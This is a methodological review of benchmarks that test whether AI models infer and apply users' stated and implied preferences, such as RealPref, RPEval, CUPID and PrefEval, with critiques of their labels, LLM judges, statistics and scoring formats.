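Some of the labels are open to dispute. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. The intended answer is to order the house drip. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn, spending the credit on food and walking to a better coffee shop later. The judge counted this as a failure to suit the situation, but someone who drinks only one kind of coffee might well prefer to wait, because a tight budget limits what they can have and doesn't necessarily change what they want.

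Two people judged 200 of the pairs. They agreed on whether the preference applied in 99.25% of situations, so readers can judge scope consistently when the situation is clear. Both confirmed the intended contrast in 180 pairs and found the opposite contrast in 16. However, the researchers had revised the situations in 107 pairs before this check, and they tested the models on the earlier wording. All 93 unrevised pairs passed the check.

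*PairPref* gives the assistant the preference in writing, so it doesn't test whether a conversation conveys the scope. Researchers could adapt its design to test this by replacing the written preference with a conversation and keeping the two situations. If human readers then disagreed about whether the preference applied, the conversation would not have made the scope clear.

### Reading a preference too narrowly

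An assistant that never extends a preference beyond the cases the user mentioned won't suggest chillies for the wrong person, but it will be of little use when the user asks about something new. RealPref uses its generalized preferences to test whether assistants can extend a preference to new cases.

A model derives each new preference from several of the user's original preferences and writes down its reasoning. Guo and colleagues require the new preference to follow from the same underlying reason as the originals, without new assumptions, and its subject to be logically adjacent to theirs.

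Seven models answered open-ended questions about the generalized preferences after a history of about 37,000 tokens. They scored lower than they had on the original preferences. Adding a sentence that reminded them to recall the user's preferences improved their scores. With the reminder, five of the models did better on the generalized preferences than they had on the original ones without it, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not.

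Low scores are a fault only if the user would endorse extending the preference, and some extensions are much safer than others. In an example from the instructions, the user prefers to buy only cruelty-free beauty products and rejects any brand that tests on animals. That user would very likely reject a floor cleaner tested on animals, because the same objection applies. But the generalized preference in the example is for natural, eco-friendly cleaning products, and a person can object to animal testing without minding synthetic detergents. The example also relies on the user's fondness for home-cooked food and hiking, which makes an interest in nature more plausible but has nothing to do with detergent.

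Inferring a taste for independent films from a taste for street food, quirky guesthouses and unusual makeup is a bigger leap. The model replaces several specific reasons, such as finding fine dining restrictive, with a personality trait, a desire for originality, and then infers from it a dislike of formulaic blockbusters. But street food and films don't seem closely related, and many adventurous eaters enjoy predictable films.

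Guo and colleagues checked the generalized preferences by hand. The checker read all the original preferences and picked the option that seemed to fit, without seeing the generalized preference. This shows that a person can guess which answer the test counts as correct, but not that the user would agree with it. The users are fictional, so nobody can ask them. Real people could settle this by listing some of their preferences, with reasons, and then rating extensions that a model proposes. Until then, a low score on the film question could reflect either a lack of initiative or sensible caution.

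The harm from a wrong guess also depends on how the assistant uses the guess. If the user turns out to love blockbusters, adding an independent film to a list of suggestions does little harm, but leaving out every blockbuster does more.

### From cheap restaurants to cheap flights

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests extensions that are easier to verify. The assistants carry out requests by calling functions, such as one that books flights, and must fill in details that the user leaves out. For example, when a user who has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car asks for a flight without naming a class, the assistant is expected to choose economy.

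The benchmark has 4,695 items of three kinds. In *Recall*, the missing detail appears repeatedly in the history. In *Induction*, it appears once, and other choices support it. In *Transfer*, it never appears, so the assistant has to infer it from choices in other domains. When the new request gave no other clues, five models that read the full history had average F1 scores of 49 on Recall, 39 on Induction and 18 on Transfer.

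Yoon and colleagues also propose PREFINE, a method in which a model writes a hypothesis about the user's preferences after each session, checks it against the whole record so far, and revises it if it doesn't fit. This raised the three scores to 78, 72 and 32, though transfer remained by far the hardest. Writing hypotheses without the check did not help, which suggests that models readily produce generalizations but need to test them against the evidence.

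Nineteen people judged whether the details that Yoon and colleagues group together express the same preference. Agreement was 89.7% for preferences about cost and 97.4% for those about party size. RealPref's generalized preferences have weaker support. But the judges were asked what the details mean, not what any particular user prefers. For example, a person may rent a compact car because it is easy to park and still fly business class.

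One of the five preferences is for doing things alone, so if a user has booked single bus seats, the assistant should book a flight for one. But the number of passengers on a trip surely depends more on who is coming than on whether the user likes doing things alone.

The benchmark also assumes that a preference holds across all of a user's sessions. When a history contains both cheap and expensive choices, the more frequent kind counts as the preference and the rest as competing evidence. This competing evidence lowered every method's score. In CUPID, the same mixture might reveal two narrower preferences, such as saving on cars and spending on hotels. An assistant that inferred both would be correct in CUPID but could lose points on this benchmark.

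### When preferences change

The most recent evidence isn't always the best evidence of what a user wants now. Suppose the makeup artist, after months of avoiding gyms, mentions that she went to one on Tuesday. She may have changed her mind, or a friend may have had a spare pass. If she has changed her mind, the old preference no longer applies; otherwise it still does, except for free visits with friends.

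CUPID's design treats an opposite preference about the same factor as a change and one about a different factor as a contrast. Kim and colleagues expected the changing items to be difficult, but most models scored highest on them, probably because models favour recent sessions. Across all items, scores were higher when the relevant sessions came near the end of the history, and in a changing item the current preference is always more recent than the one it replaced.

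The high scores are therefore weak evidence that models recognize when a preference has changed. A model that always trusted the latest session would do well on these items, but it would also conclude that the makeup artist now likes gyms. The two models with the best overall scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did worse on changing items than on consistent ones, as one would expect if they relied less on the latest session. To distinguish recognizing a change from trusting the latest session, researchers could add items in which that session is a one-off exception and the older preference still holds.

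RealPref does not cover such cases. Guo and colleagues leave preferences that later change, or that depend on conditions, to future work.

### What would justify a scope label

A conversation shows where a preference stops only if it includes a case where the preference doesn't apply. For example, the user who found the chain hotel characterless might add that a twelve-room hotel in York was lovely. If the probability of her saying this is 40% when she dislikes only large chains and 2% when she dislikes all hotels, the remark raises the odds of the first reading over the second by a factor of 20. Another complaint about a chain would hardly change those odds.

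Each dimension of scope needs its own contrast:

| Dimension | What the hotel story leaves open | A remark that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether she dislikes small hotels too | "The twelve-room place in York was lovely." |
| Person | Whether she would choose the same way for others | "I put my parents in a chain, since they like a big buffet." |
| Occasion | Whether she makes exceptions | "For a six o'clock flight I'll sleep in anything next to the terminal." |
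| Time | Whether the dislike will last | "I was saying the same thing ten years ago." |

The contrast works best when little else differs between the two cases. If the hotel in York was also half the price and she was there on honeymoon, its size may have had nothing to do with how much she liked it.

A short dialogue can't contrast situations along every dimension without reading like a questionnaire, but it needs only the contrasts that the test query depends on. If the query is about a family drive, the dialogue should show what the user does when the children come along, but it can leave open whether the user's taste for hard routes extends to cycling. The writer of the dialogue would have to know which boundary the query will test, but not the query itself.

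Researchers can then check the conversation by giving it to readers with several requests, some inside the intended scope and some outside, and asking whether the preference applies to each. If many readers can't tell, they can add a contrast to the conversation, narrow the target preference to what the conversation supports, or accept more than one answer as correct.

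## Inferring a preference and acting on it as separate abilities

Suppose the makeup artist asks for ways to stay active in her free time, and the assistant recommends a gym. The answer is bad, but it doesn't reveal what went wrong. There are at least four possible causes:

- The assistant did not find the cue, because her treadmill joke was 100,000 tokens back in a conversation about unwinding after work.
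- It found the joke but did not infer a preference from it.
- It inferred that gyms bore her but judged that this didn't matter here, perhaps because it took her question to be about health.
- It judged that the preference applied, then wrote the usual list of suggestions anyway.

Better search would fix only the failure to find the cue. Errors also compound across the four steps, so an assistant that gets each step right 90% of the time, given that it got the earlier steps right, will complete all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

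### What each response format tests

The format of the test determines how many of these steps the assistant has to complete.

| Task | Steps the assistant must complete |
|---|---|
| Write down the user's preference | Find the cue, infer the preference |
| Judge whether a written preference applies to a request | Judge whether it applies |
| Judge whether the preference implied in a past conversation applies | Infer the preference, judge whether it applies |
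| Say whether one suggestion would suit the user (true or false) | Find, infer, judge |
| Write a free answer | Find, infer, judge, carry the judgement into the answer |

Only the task with a written preference isolates a single step. To learn about the other steps, researchers have to compare formats on the same items, or supply the result of an earlier step and measure how much the answers improve.

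Guo and colleagues suggest how to interpret such comparisons in RealPref. If an assistant does badly on true-or-false questions, it probably failed to retrieve or recognize the preference. If it does well on those but its free answers show no awareness of the preference, it probably fails to use the preference without a prompt. If it has the preference at hand and still writes an unsuitable answer, it has trouble planning the answer. This interpretation is sensible, but RealPref's true-or-false questions ask whether a suggestion "would be the one for me", which prompts the assistant to consider the user. The free questions don't, so the two formats differ in more than the amount of writing.

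Feng and colleagues used two formats in RPEval. In one, the model chose a label for a preference (Ignore, Support or Dominate). In the other, it wrote an answer, and an LLM judge decided whether the answer matched the intended label. These are the shares of correct responses for single preferences, with the plainest prompt:

| Model | Task | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Choose a label | 26% | 34% | 92% |
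| GPT-4.1 | Write an answer | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Choose a label | 2% | 74% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Write an answer | 46% | 94% | 60% |

GPT-4.1 chose the wrong label for most Support items, yet all its written answers for those items passed. Feng and colleagues explain that a model can pick the wrong label and still follow the preference when it writes. But GPT-4.1 also scored perfectly on Dominate items, which suggests that the judge accepts similar answers for both labels. If so, written answers are weak evidence of whether the model understood how much the user cares.

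The results for Qwen2.5-7B show that a good answer can also have several causes. This small model almost never chose the label Ignore, but when it wrote answers, it left out the preference in nearly half the cases where it should have. It may judge better when writing an answer than when choosing a label. More likely, it often overlooks preferences, since it also failed 40% of the Dominate items. Overlooking a preference gives the correct result when the label is Ignore.

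### RealPref's scores for free answers

In RealPref, the judge for free answers is Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic. It gives each answer three separate marks.

| Mark | Awareness | Alignment | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention or reflection of the preference | Clearly violates it | Off topic |
| 2 | Mentions it, but incompletely or wrongly | Mostly inconsistent with it | No useful advice, or only a request for more information |
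| 3 | States it correctly in an otherwise generic answer | Partly consistent | Vague advice, or useful advice with an apology for not knowing the preference |
| 4 | States it correctly and works it into the answer | Consistent | Specific, useful advice |
| 5 | States it correctly and centres the answer on it | Fully consistent, with tailored suggestions and explanations | Detailed advice with several ideas |

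Every awareness mark above 1 requires the answer to mention the preference. Guo and colleagues reason that an assistant aware of a preference would mention it when using it. But people often act on a preference without mentioning it. For example, someone who knows that a friend is a vegetarian can book a suitable restaurant without saying why.

Two hypothetical answers to the makeup artist could both total 10 points, although only the first does what she wants. The first suggests a salsa night, a street festival with an open dance floor and a flash mob rehearsal, with useful details about each, and never mentions gyms. On a strict reading of the criteria, it gets 1 for awareness, 4 for alignment and 5 for quality. The second begins, "Since you find gym workouts monotonous and prefer spontaneous activities like dancing", but then gives a detailed, generic list that includes both a dance class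 and a gym programme. It gets 3 for awareness, 2 for alignment and 5 for quality.

The mark for the silent answer is somewhat debatable. The answer does "reflect" the preference, so it doesn't quite fit the description of a 1, but it fits the description of a 2 even less.

An assistant that knows nothing about the user could suggest three dance events by luck, and the judge can't tell luck from knowledge unless the answer mentions the preference. A mention also lets the user correct a wrong inference, which is more useful when she never stated the preference. But these reasons make a mention a form of courtesy or evidence, so it would be clearer to score it separately. To check for awareness, researchers could ask the assistant afterwards which preference it had used.

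The awareness scale also affects comparisons between methods. One of RealPref's methods for improving answers shows the assistant three example answers, and the published one opens with "Given your preference for boutique guesthouses". An assistant could raise its awareness score by copying that opening, without getting better at inferring preferences.

RPEval counts some mentions of a user's preferences as errors. In one example, a user who enjoys competitive video games asks for crafts to calm a restless child. GPT-4.1 suggested suitable crafts, such as puzzles and origami, but mentioned the user's gaming at both the beginning and the end. Feng and colleagues class this as verbose generation, one of five errors that their judge rates from 0 to 5 for severity. The others are following a preference so closely that the answer omits good general suggestions, mixing general and preference-based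 suggestions when the user wants only one kind, neglecting a preference that matters, and giving impractical advice.

### How far to trust the judges

Guo and colleagues compared the scores from their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with human scores on 100 randomly chosen answers. The correlation was 0.875 for awareness, 0.890 for alignment, 0.853 for answer quality and 0.878 overall. They also had a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score 2,000 answers, and the overall correlation between its scores and Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.855.

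These figures are good evidence that the judge ranks answers in roughly the order that people would, but not that it gives the same marks. If people gave four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gave them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would still be 1. The mix of answers also raises the correlation, because marks of 1, 2 and 5 were somewhat more common than 3 and 4, and clear successes and failures are the easiest to agree on. There is much less evidence on agreement among people. Two of them scored the same 20 answers, with a kappa of 0.77.

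The weighted kappa of 0.87 between RPEval's judge and human annotators is a stricter measure than a correlation in one respect, since kappa falls when one rater is consistently harsher than the other. But it gives little weight to small disagreements. On RPEval's scale from 0 to 5, a one-point disagreement counts only a twenty-fifth as much as a five-point one. Feng and colleagues don't report how many answers the figure is based on.

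In both benchmarks, the human raters followed the same criteria as the judge, so high agreement between them can't reveal a fault in the criteria. A person who applied RealPref's awareness scale strictly would also give the silent answer a 1. Agreement also doesn't show that the target preference or the intended label is right, because the judges treat it as correct. RPEval has a further conflict of interest because GPT-4.1 wrote most of the data, judges the answers and is one of the models under test.

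### Deciding compared with answering

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, published in September 2026, Jang, Jun and Lee tried to find the step at which assistants go wrong when they use a preference they should ignore. They tested four open models from the Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Their data came from RPEval and from BenchPreS, a benchmark of stated preferences that suit only some situations.

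The researchers used 150 RPEval queries, each with about five preferences. In the stated version, the model received the preferences in writing, and in the implied version it received past conversations. They merged Support and Dominate into a single label, Apply, so their results don't measure strength. They also renamed Ignore as Suppress. The implied version has 163 preferences to apply and 641 to suppress, and the numbers are almost the same in the stated version.

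In the *Direct Decision* condition, the model only labelled each preference, and in *Direct Generation* it only answered the query. GPT-5.4 turned each preference into a checklist and scored each answer from 1 to 10 on two measures. *Fulfilment* is how well the answer satisfied the preferences that applied, and *leakage* is how much it reflected the ones that did not. The table gives the results for the two larger models.

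| Model | Preferences | Applicable ones marked Apply | Inapplicable ones marked Suppress | Fulfilment | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Stated | 98% | 80% | 7.90 | 8.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Implied | 82% | 75% | 7.19 | 6.21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Stated | 94% | 74% | 8.18 | 8.30 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Implied | 83% | 74% | 6.99 | 6.77 |

Both models missed more of the applicable preferences when users only implied them. For Qwen, the difference was 16 percentage points, or about 26 preferences, which is too large to attribute to chance.

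Leakage more likely fell because a model can't leak a preference it never inferred than because Qwen got better at judging when preferences apply. Qwen was slightly worse at marking preferences as inapplicable in the implied version. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that the researchers tested separately, fits this explanation. With little reasoning, its leakage fell from 7.11 for stated preferences to 3.29 for implied ones, while its fulfilment fell from 7.10 to 5.37.

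However, the comparison doesn't isolate inference. As discussed earlier, some of RPEval's dialogues may not justify their inherited labels. The answering prompts also differ. For stated preferences, the model is told to consider which information is relevant to the current situation, while for implied preferences it is told to infer what the user expected in similar past interactions and meet those expectations.

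Translation could also affect the results. The original data were in Chinese, and the researchers had GPT-5.4 translate each unique sentence once, reused that translation wherever the sentence appeared, and then corrected omissions, typing errors and mistranslations by hand. A sentence such as "The user is a vegetarian" translates well this way, but a sarcastic reply may not, because its meaning depends on the sentence before it. The translation could therefore have weakened the implied version more than the stated one.

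A correct Apply label does not prove that the model inferred the preference. If the past conversation was about restaurants and the user now asks for a restaurant, the model can mark the conversation as relevant without working out what kind of restaurant the user likes.

### The shift toward applying preferences

The gap between deciding which preferences apply and answering accordingly was widest on BenchPreS. When Gemma-4-31B only had to label preferences, it correctly marked 99% of the inapplicable ones, but its answers had a leakage score of 9.44 out of 10, where higher is worse. The two figures aren't on the same scale, since the judge gives one leakage score for all the inapplicable preferences in an item. Still, a score that high would be very unlikely if the answers had mostly followed the labels.

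The researchers added a *Decide+Answer* condition, in which the model labels the preferences and then writes the answer in the same response. Labelling first reduced leakage for every model and dataset, but the labels usually became worse. On the implied RPEval items, Qwen's share of correct Suppress labels fell from 75% to 65% and Gemma's from 74% to 63%, while both models marked more of the applicable preferences correctly. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, wrong labels that the answer followed outnumbered correct labels that the answer ignored, so most errors in this condition arose when the model chose the label rather than when it wrote the answer.

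The researchers also looked for signs that the models had the right information while answering. They trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a preference applies. The training data came from the labelling task and the test data from the answering task. In the middle and later layers, the probes ranked a randomly chosen applicable preference above an inapplicable one at least 80% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, and no preference appeared in both the training and the test data.

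A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In one of the models, the researchers found no consistent link between the probe's confidence and whether the model behaved correctly. A probe for whether a preference applies also doesn't show whether the model inferred what the preference is.

A model could choose worse labels because it has become less able to tell the cases apart or because it has become readier to say Apply. To separate these explanations, the researchers read off the probability the model gave to each label and calculated a score:

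*s* = log *p*(Apply) − log *p*(Suppress)

Researchers compared three prompts. One asked only for labels, one asked for labels followed by the fixed sentence "Task completed", and one asked for labels followed by a personalized answer. They measured the score before the model had written any answer, so only the instruction to write an answer, and not the answer itself, could affect the score.

On implied preferences, asking for an answer raised the average score by between 0.54 (Qwen3.5-27B) and 1.45 (Ministral-3-14B). Asking for the fixed sentence left it about the same in three models and lowered it in Gemma. A rise of 1.45 multiplies the odds of Apply by about 4.3, which would raise a one-in-three chance of Apply to 68%. Although the models became more likely to choose Apply, their ability to rank applicable preferences above inapplicable ones changed by no more than the margin the researchers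 had set for noise in 11 of the 12 combinations.

The size of this shift depends heavily on how the instruction is worded, at least for implied preferences. The original instruction told the model to use the preferences it had marked as relevant. When the researchers replaced it with a plainer request for an answer consistent with the labels, Ministral-3-14B's shift on implied preferences fell from 1.45 to 0.35, so the request for an answer can't account for all of the original shift.

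If the shift causes wrong labels, removing it should reduce them. The researchers estimated the average shift on a fifth of the data and subtracted it from the scores on the rest. On implied preferences, the share of correct Suppress labels rose in all four models, from 46% to 61% in the smallest and by 4 to 11 points in the others. They also had each model label the preferences in a separate request, then gave it those labels when it answered. This reduced leakage in all four models compared with asking only for an answer, but for the two Ministral models, leakage on implied preferences was higher than in the Decide+Answer condition. Longer reasoning did not help GPT-OSS-20B, whose leakage on implied preferences rose from 3.29 to 3.48.

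These results seem to conflict with those of Feng and colleagues, who found that models were bad at recognizing inapplicable preferences even when they only had to choose a label. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also offer different options. Feng and colleagues describe each label by what the assistant would do, such as "disregarding past preferences", and include Support as a compromise. Jang, Jun and Lee explain when to choose each label and offer no middle option. In Feng and colleagues' three-way version, an unsure model can settle on Support and get every Ignore item wrong.

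### What to do when the evidence is weak

An assistant that is unsure about a preference can apply it, ignore it or ask the user about it. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (October 2026), Dey, Das and colleagues studied when people want the assistant to ask. In their example, a user tells the assistant that she favours savoury food, later mentions some bakeries she has been visiting, and finally describes a sweet treat that she now enjoys. The researchers describe her preference as *established* at first, then *uncertain*, then *revised*.

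The researchers distinguish five strategies. The assistant can act on the preference by naming a good savoury bakery, or ask an open question about what the user wants. It can confirm the preference ("is that still what you're in the mood for today?"), or hedge by offering different options. It can also recalibrate by dropping the old preference and starting over. They showed people 500 dialogues in five languages, with three annotators for each, and had them choose between responses that used different strategies.

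| State of the preference | Chose acting on it | Chose asking | Chose confirming | Chose hedging | Chose recalibrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 26.2% |

People clearly didn't want the assistant to act on an uncertain preference as if it were settled, but they were almost evenly split on whether it should ask, confirm or hedge instead, so the benchmark accepts any of the three.

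Dey and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, on uncertain preferences in two formats. When the models chose among four responses, they picked an acceptable one 82.4% of the time. When they wrote their own, only 36.9% of the responses used an acceptable strategy. Two of the four options were always acceptable, so random choices would score 50%. Correcting for guessing lowers 82.4% to about 65%, which is still far above 36.9%. When told which strategy to use, the models used it 95% of the time. They could evidently write a suitable response but usually didn't unless told how, which resembles the pattern that Jang, Jun and Lee found.

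Some of the remaining gap may come from the scoring. Many answers combine strategies, and the benchmark counts only the most prominent one. For uncertain preferences, 91% of the answers acted on the preference to some extent, often while also asking a question or hedging. An answer that recommends two savoury places and then asks whether the user would like something sweet today could count as a failure, though many users would be happy with it.

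The benchmark's definition of uncertainty matters even more for implied preferences. Three LLM judges decide whether the user has hinted at a preference or asserted it, and only an assertion can make it established. The rule uses the clearest single expression so far and does not add up the evidence, so even if a user hinted at the same preference in ten conversations, acting on it without asking would still count as wrong. If the judges classed all the makeup artist's remarks as hints, an assistant that recommended a dance night without asking would fail, although the same recommendation could earn high marks for alignment and quality in RealPref. An assistant that only asked her what she enjoys would pass this benchmark, but RealPref would give it a 2 for answer quality.

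Neither rule seems right for every case. One joke about treadmills justifies asking a question or offering a varied list, while several consistent stories justify a recommendation. The human choices don't establish how much evidence a recommendation needs, because the uncertain dialogues include both preferences the user has only hinted at and preferences that seem to be changing, like the taste for savoury food. People may be more likely to want a question when they have just sent mixed signals.

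A forced choice between Apply and Suppress hides differences in confidence. Suppose that after reading a conversation, the best possible reader would give a 60% chance that the preference applies. That reader should answer Apply, and will be wrong in 40% of such cases even though its estimate was right. A reader who is certain that the preference applies will also answer Apply and get the same score, so the first reader gets no credit for recognizing how weak the evidence is.

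Asking for the probability that a preference applies would separate inferring the preference from acting on it. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the preference applied and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the preference applies in 60% of cases, a reader who always says 60% averages 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A reader who always says 100% averages 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40. Researchers could use this score for the labelling task if the labels reflect what the conversations support.

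For free-form answers, the right response to doubt also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the makeup artist might hate gyms, including one gym class among five suggestions would waste only a few seconds of her time, and asking her first would be more trouble than it saves. The user who would "rather avoid anything with peanuts" may only dislike the taste, but an assistant suggesting snacks should leave peanuts out even if an allergy is unlikely. It doesn't need to ask, because there are plenty of other snacks. If the user wanted help deciding whether to eat at a restaurant that cooks with peanut oil, asking about an allergy would be well worth the interruption.

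## How much performance falls when preferences are implied

To find out how much harder implied preferences are, researchers have to keep the preference and the request the same and change only how the user conveys the preference. Otherwise, a low score on implied preferences could have other causes, such as difficult requests or a strict judge. RPEval and RealPref both allow this comparison, though for different tasks.

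### RPEval: the same preferences, stated and implied

Feng and colleagues tested two models from 2024 (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B) and two from 2025 (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5). Each model chose a label (Ignore, Support or Dominate) for each pair of preference and request, once with the preference stated and once with a dialogue that implied it. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct labels with the plainest prompt, first for stated preferences and then for implied ones.

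| Model | Overall | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% → 46% | 6% → 4% | 56% → 66% | 94% → 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% → 44% | 26% → 8% | 34% → 36% | 92% → 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% → 43% | 22% → 10% | 72% → 58% | 82% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% → 38% | 2% → 2% | 74% → 60% | 30% → 52% |

Three of the four models did worse overall when users only implied their preferences. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, scored only slightly above the 33% expected from random guessing in both versions. Its score rose on Dominate items and fell on Support items, so it probably just chose Dominate more often.

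These percentages seem to come from few items. RPEval's test set has 953, but a chart in the paper gives 150 for each single-preference setting, and the scores fit the smaller number. Most of the scores for single labels are even percentages, as they would be with 50 items per label, and each overall score is the plain average of the three. If *p* is the share of correct answers for a label, the standard error of an overall score is:

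SE = √[(1/9) × Σ *p*(1 − *p*)/50]

GPT-5's score has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points with stated preferences and 3.3 with implied ones, so the difference between the two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 points. GPT-5's overall fall of 6 points could therefore be due to chance, and so could GPT-4.1's fall of 7. Chance is unlikely to explain DeepSeek-V3's fall of 16 points, since its margin is just under 10. These margins treat the stated and implied versions as separate samples. They may be narrower if both versions use the same items, but calculating that would require item-by-item results.

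The clearest loss is on Dominate items, where the answer must follow the preference. GPT-5 fell from 47 correct labels out of 50 to 34, and DeepSeek-V3 from 41 to 30. Both drops are too large to attribute to chance, while GPT-4.1 lost only two items. GPT-5 may have underestimated how much the users cared, or it may have correctly read dialogues that conveyed weaker preferences than the originals. Nobody reported checking whether the dialogues kept the preferences' original strength.

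The drop also depends on the prompt. With the plainest prompt, the four models' average overall score was 6.5 points lower for implied preferences than for stated ones. When the prompt told the models to decide whether and how to use the preferences, the difference shrank to about 1.5 points. When they had to reason step by step after seeing a worked example, it was 7.5 points, mainly because the reasoning helped more with stated preferences.

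Feng and colleagues also gave the models several preferences at once and measured the share they labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's score fell from 50% to 22% when a dialogue replaced each stated preference, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 36% to 27%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 stayed within one percentage point of their earlier scores. Most preferences in these sets are irrelevant to the request, so a model that treats every past conversation as relevant can easily do worse than random guessing.

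### RP-Reasoner

Feng and colleagues also propose RP-Reasoner, a method for deciding how to use a preference. It treats the three labels as possible intentions behind the request and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ P(*q* | *i*, *m*) × P(*i* | *m*)

Here *i* is the intention, *q* is the request and *m* is what the assistant remembers of the user's preferences. The first term on the right is how likely a user with that intention is to phrase the request this way. The second is how likely a user with those preferences is to have that intention.

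For example, a parent who favours meat and soy asks for fresh, healthy dishes because their child now likes vegetables. A parent who wanted the menu to follow their own diet would probably have asked for high-protein dishes. The wording is therefore evidence against Dominate and fits Ignore best.

RP-Reasoner has the model rank the three intentions twice, once for each term, rather than calculating these probabilities. It then picks the intention with the lowest total rank. Suppose the first ranking is Ignore, Support, Dominate, and the second is Support, Ignore, Dominate. The totals are 3 for Ignore, 3 for Support and 6 for Dominate, so RP-Reasoner chooses between Ignore and Support at random.

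With RP-Reasoner, GPT-4.1 labelled 77% of stated and 75% of implied preferences correctly. GPT-5 got 76% and 77%, and DeepSeek-V3 got 73% and 71%. The published scores for Qwen2.5-7B are 56% in both versions, with identical figures for all three labels, which may be a copying error.

If the dialogues had lost much of the information in the written preferences, no method should do equally well on both. The scores are therefore some evidence that the dialogues kept the information the labels depend on. The small sample limits this evidence, since GPT-4.1's margin of error is about 9 points and its results are compatible with a real loss of 10 points.

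Another explanation is that the model can largely guess the label from the request alone, so it hardly needs the preference in either version. This is less likely in RPEval, because Feng and colleagues generated preferences for all three labels to go with each request. Most requests should therefore not favour one label. But some of the Dominate items come from PrefEval, whose requests are written so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. A model might recognize such requests and guess the label.

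Topic overlap alone is also a poor guide to the label. When Feng and colleagues used only the similarity in meaning between the request and the written preference, they got 36% of the labels right, barely more than chance. On implied preferences, GPT-4.1 with RP-Reasoner correctly labelled 64% of Support items and 90% of Dominate items, so something in its input distinguished the two. To test whether that was the dialogue, researchers could run RP-Reasoner with no dialogue or with a different user's. If the score stayed near 75%, the equal results would be weak evidence of what the dialogues conveyed.

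Some of RP-Reasoner's advantage over the plain prompt may come from its instructions, which include worked examples and explain the labels more fully, for instance by adding that ignoring a Dominate preference makes the response incorrect. The fuller instructions would help with both stated and implied preferences, so they affect the size of the improvement more than the comparison between the two versions.

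### RealPref's four expression types

RealPref expresses each preference in four ways, two stated and two implied, ranging from a direct statement to experiences spread over several sessions. Guo and colleagues compared the four using open-ended answers and a conversation history of about 37,000 tokens. Scores for awareness, alignment and answer quality were noticeably lower when the preference was implied, though not for every model.

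They used a *sign test*, which counts how often one form scores higher than another for the same preference and tests whether the imbalance could be due to chance. In the table, "yes" means the difference was significant for all three scores.

| Models | Direct statement above contextualized mention | Direct statement above both implied forms | Contextualized mention above both implied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
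| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024), Qwen3-235B (2025) | No | No | No |

Gemini and DeepSeek did significantly worse when the user stated the preference plainly within a longer conversation instead of on its own, but implying the preference caused no further significant loss. Only the two GPT-5 models clearly did worse because the preference was implied, rather than because it was surrounded by other conversation. No model performed significantly differently between stylistic expression and experience feedback.

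Guo and colleagues suggest that the form of expression makes little difference to weaker models such as Llama and Qwen3-235B because they rarely look for preferences when they write freely. Their lack of a decline doesn't mean they are good at inference, since an assistant that always gives generic advice would score equally badly on all four forms.

The true-or-false questions are more directly about the user. On a sample of 30% of the benchmark with experience cues, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67.9%. Guessing would score 50% on average, so these scores correspond to inferring the answers to about 63% and 36% of the questions and guessing the rest. Repeated runs gave almost the same scores, which is reassuring because most of RealPref's results come from a single run.

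Longer histories also made the free answers worse. The scores of both GPT-5 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell significantly each time the history grew, from 2,000 to 37,000, 72,000 and then 142,000 tokens. When Guo and colleagues kept the length at 142,000 tokens but put most of the unrelated conversation after the cues, the GPT-5 models' scores fell again, but DeepSeek's did not fall significantly. Qwen3-235B's score fell only at the first increase in length, and Gemini's did not fall at any of them.

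All of these length tests used experience cues. They show that long histories make implied preferences harder for assistants to use, but not whether the effect is smaller for stated preferences. To find out, researchers would have to test histories of different lengths with both stated and implied preferences.

### Early results from PrefEval

PrefEval (Zhao and colleagues, February 2025) found that most of the models it tested followed even a stated preference less than 10% of the time after ten exchanges of unrelated conversation (about 3,000 tokens), unless the prompt included a reminder. The table shows results for three of the strongest models of 2024 on restaurant requests.

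| Model | 10 exchanges, no reminder | 10 exchanges, reminder | 300 exchanges, no reminder | 300 exchanges, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder was a single sentence telling the model to consider the user's preference. It helped a lot when histories were short, so the models must often have been able to find and follow the preference but failed to do so without the reminder. With 300 exchanges, or about 103,000 tokens, only o1-preview still benefited.

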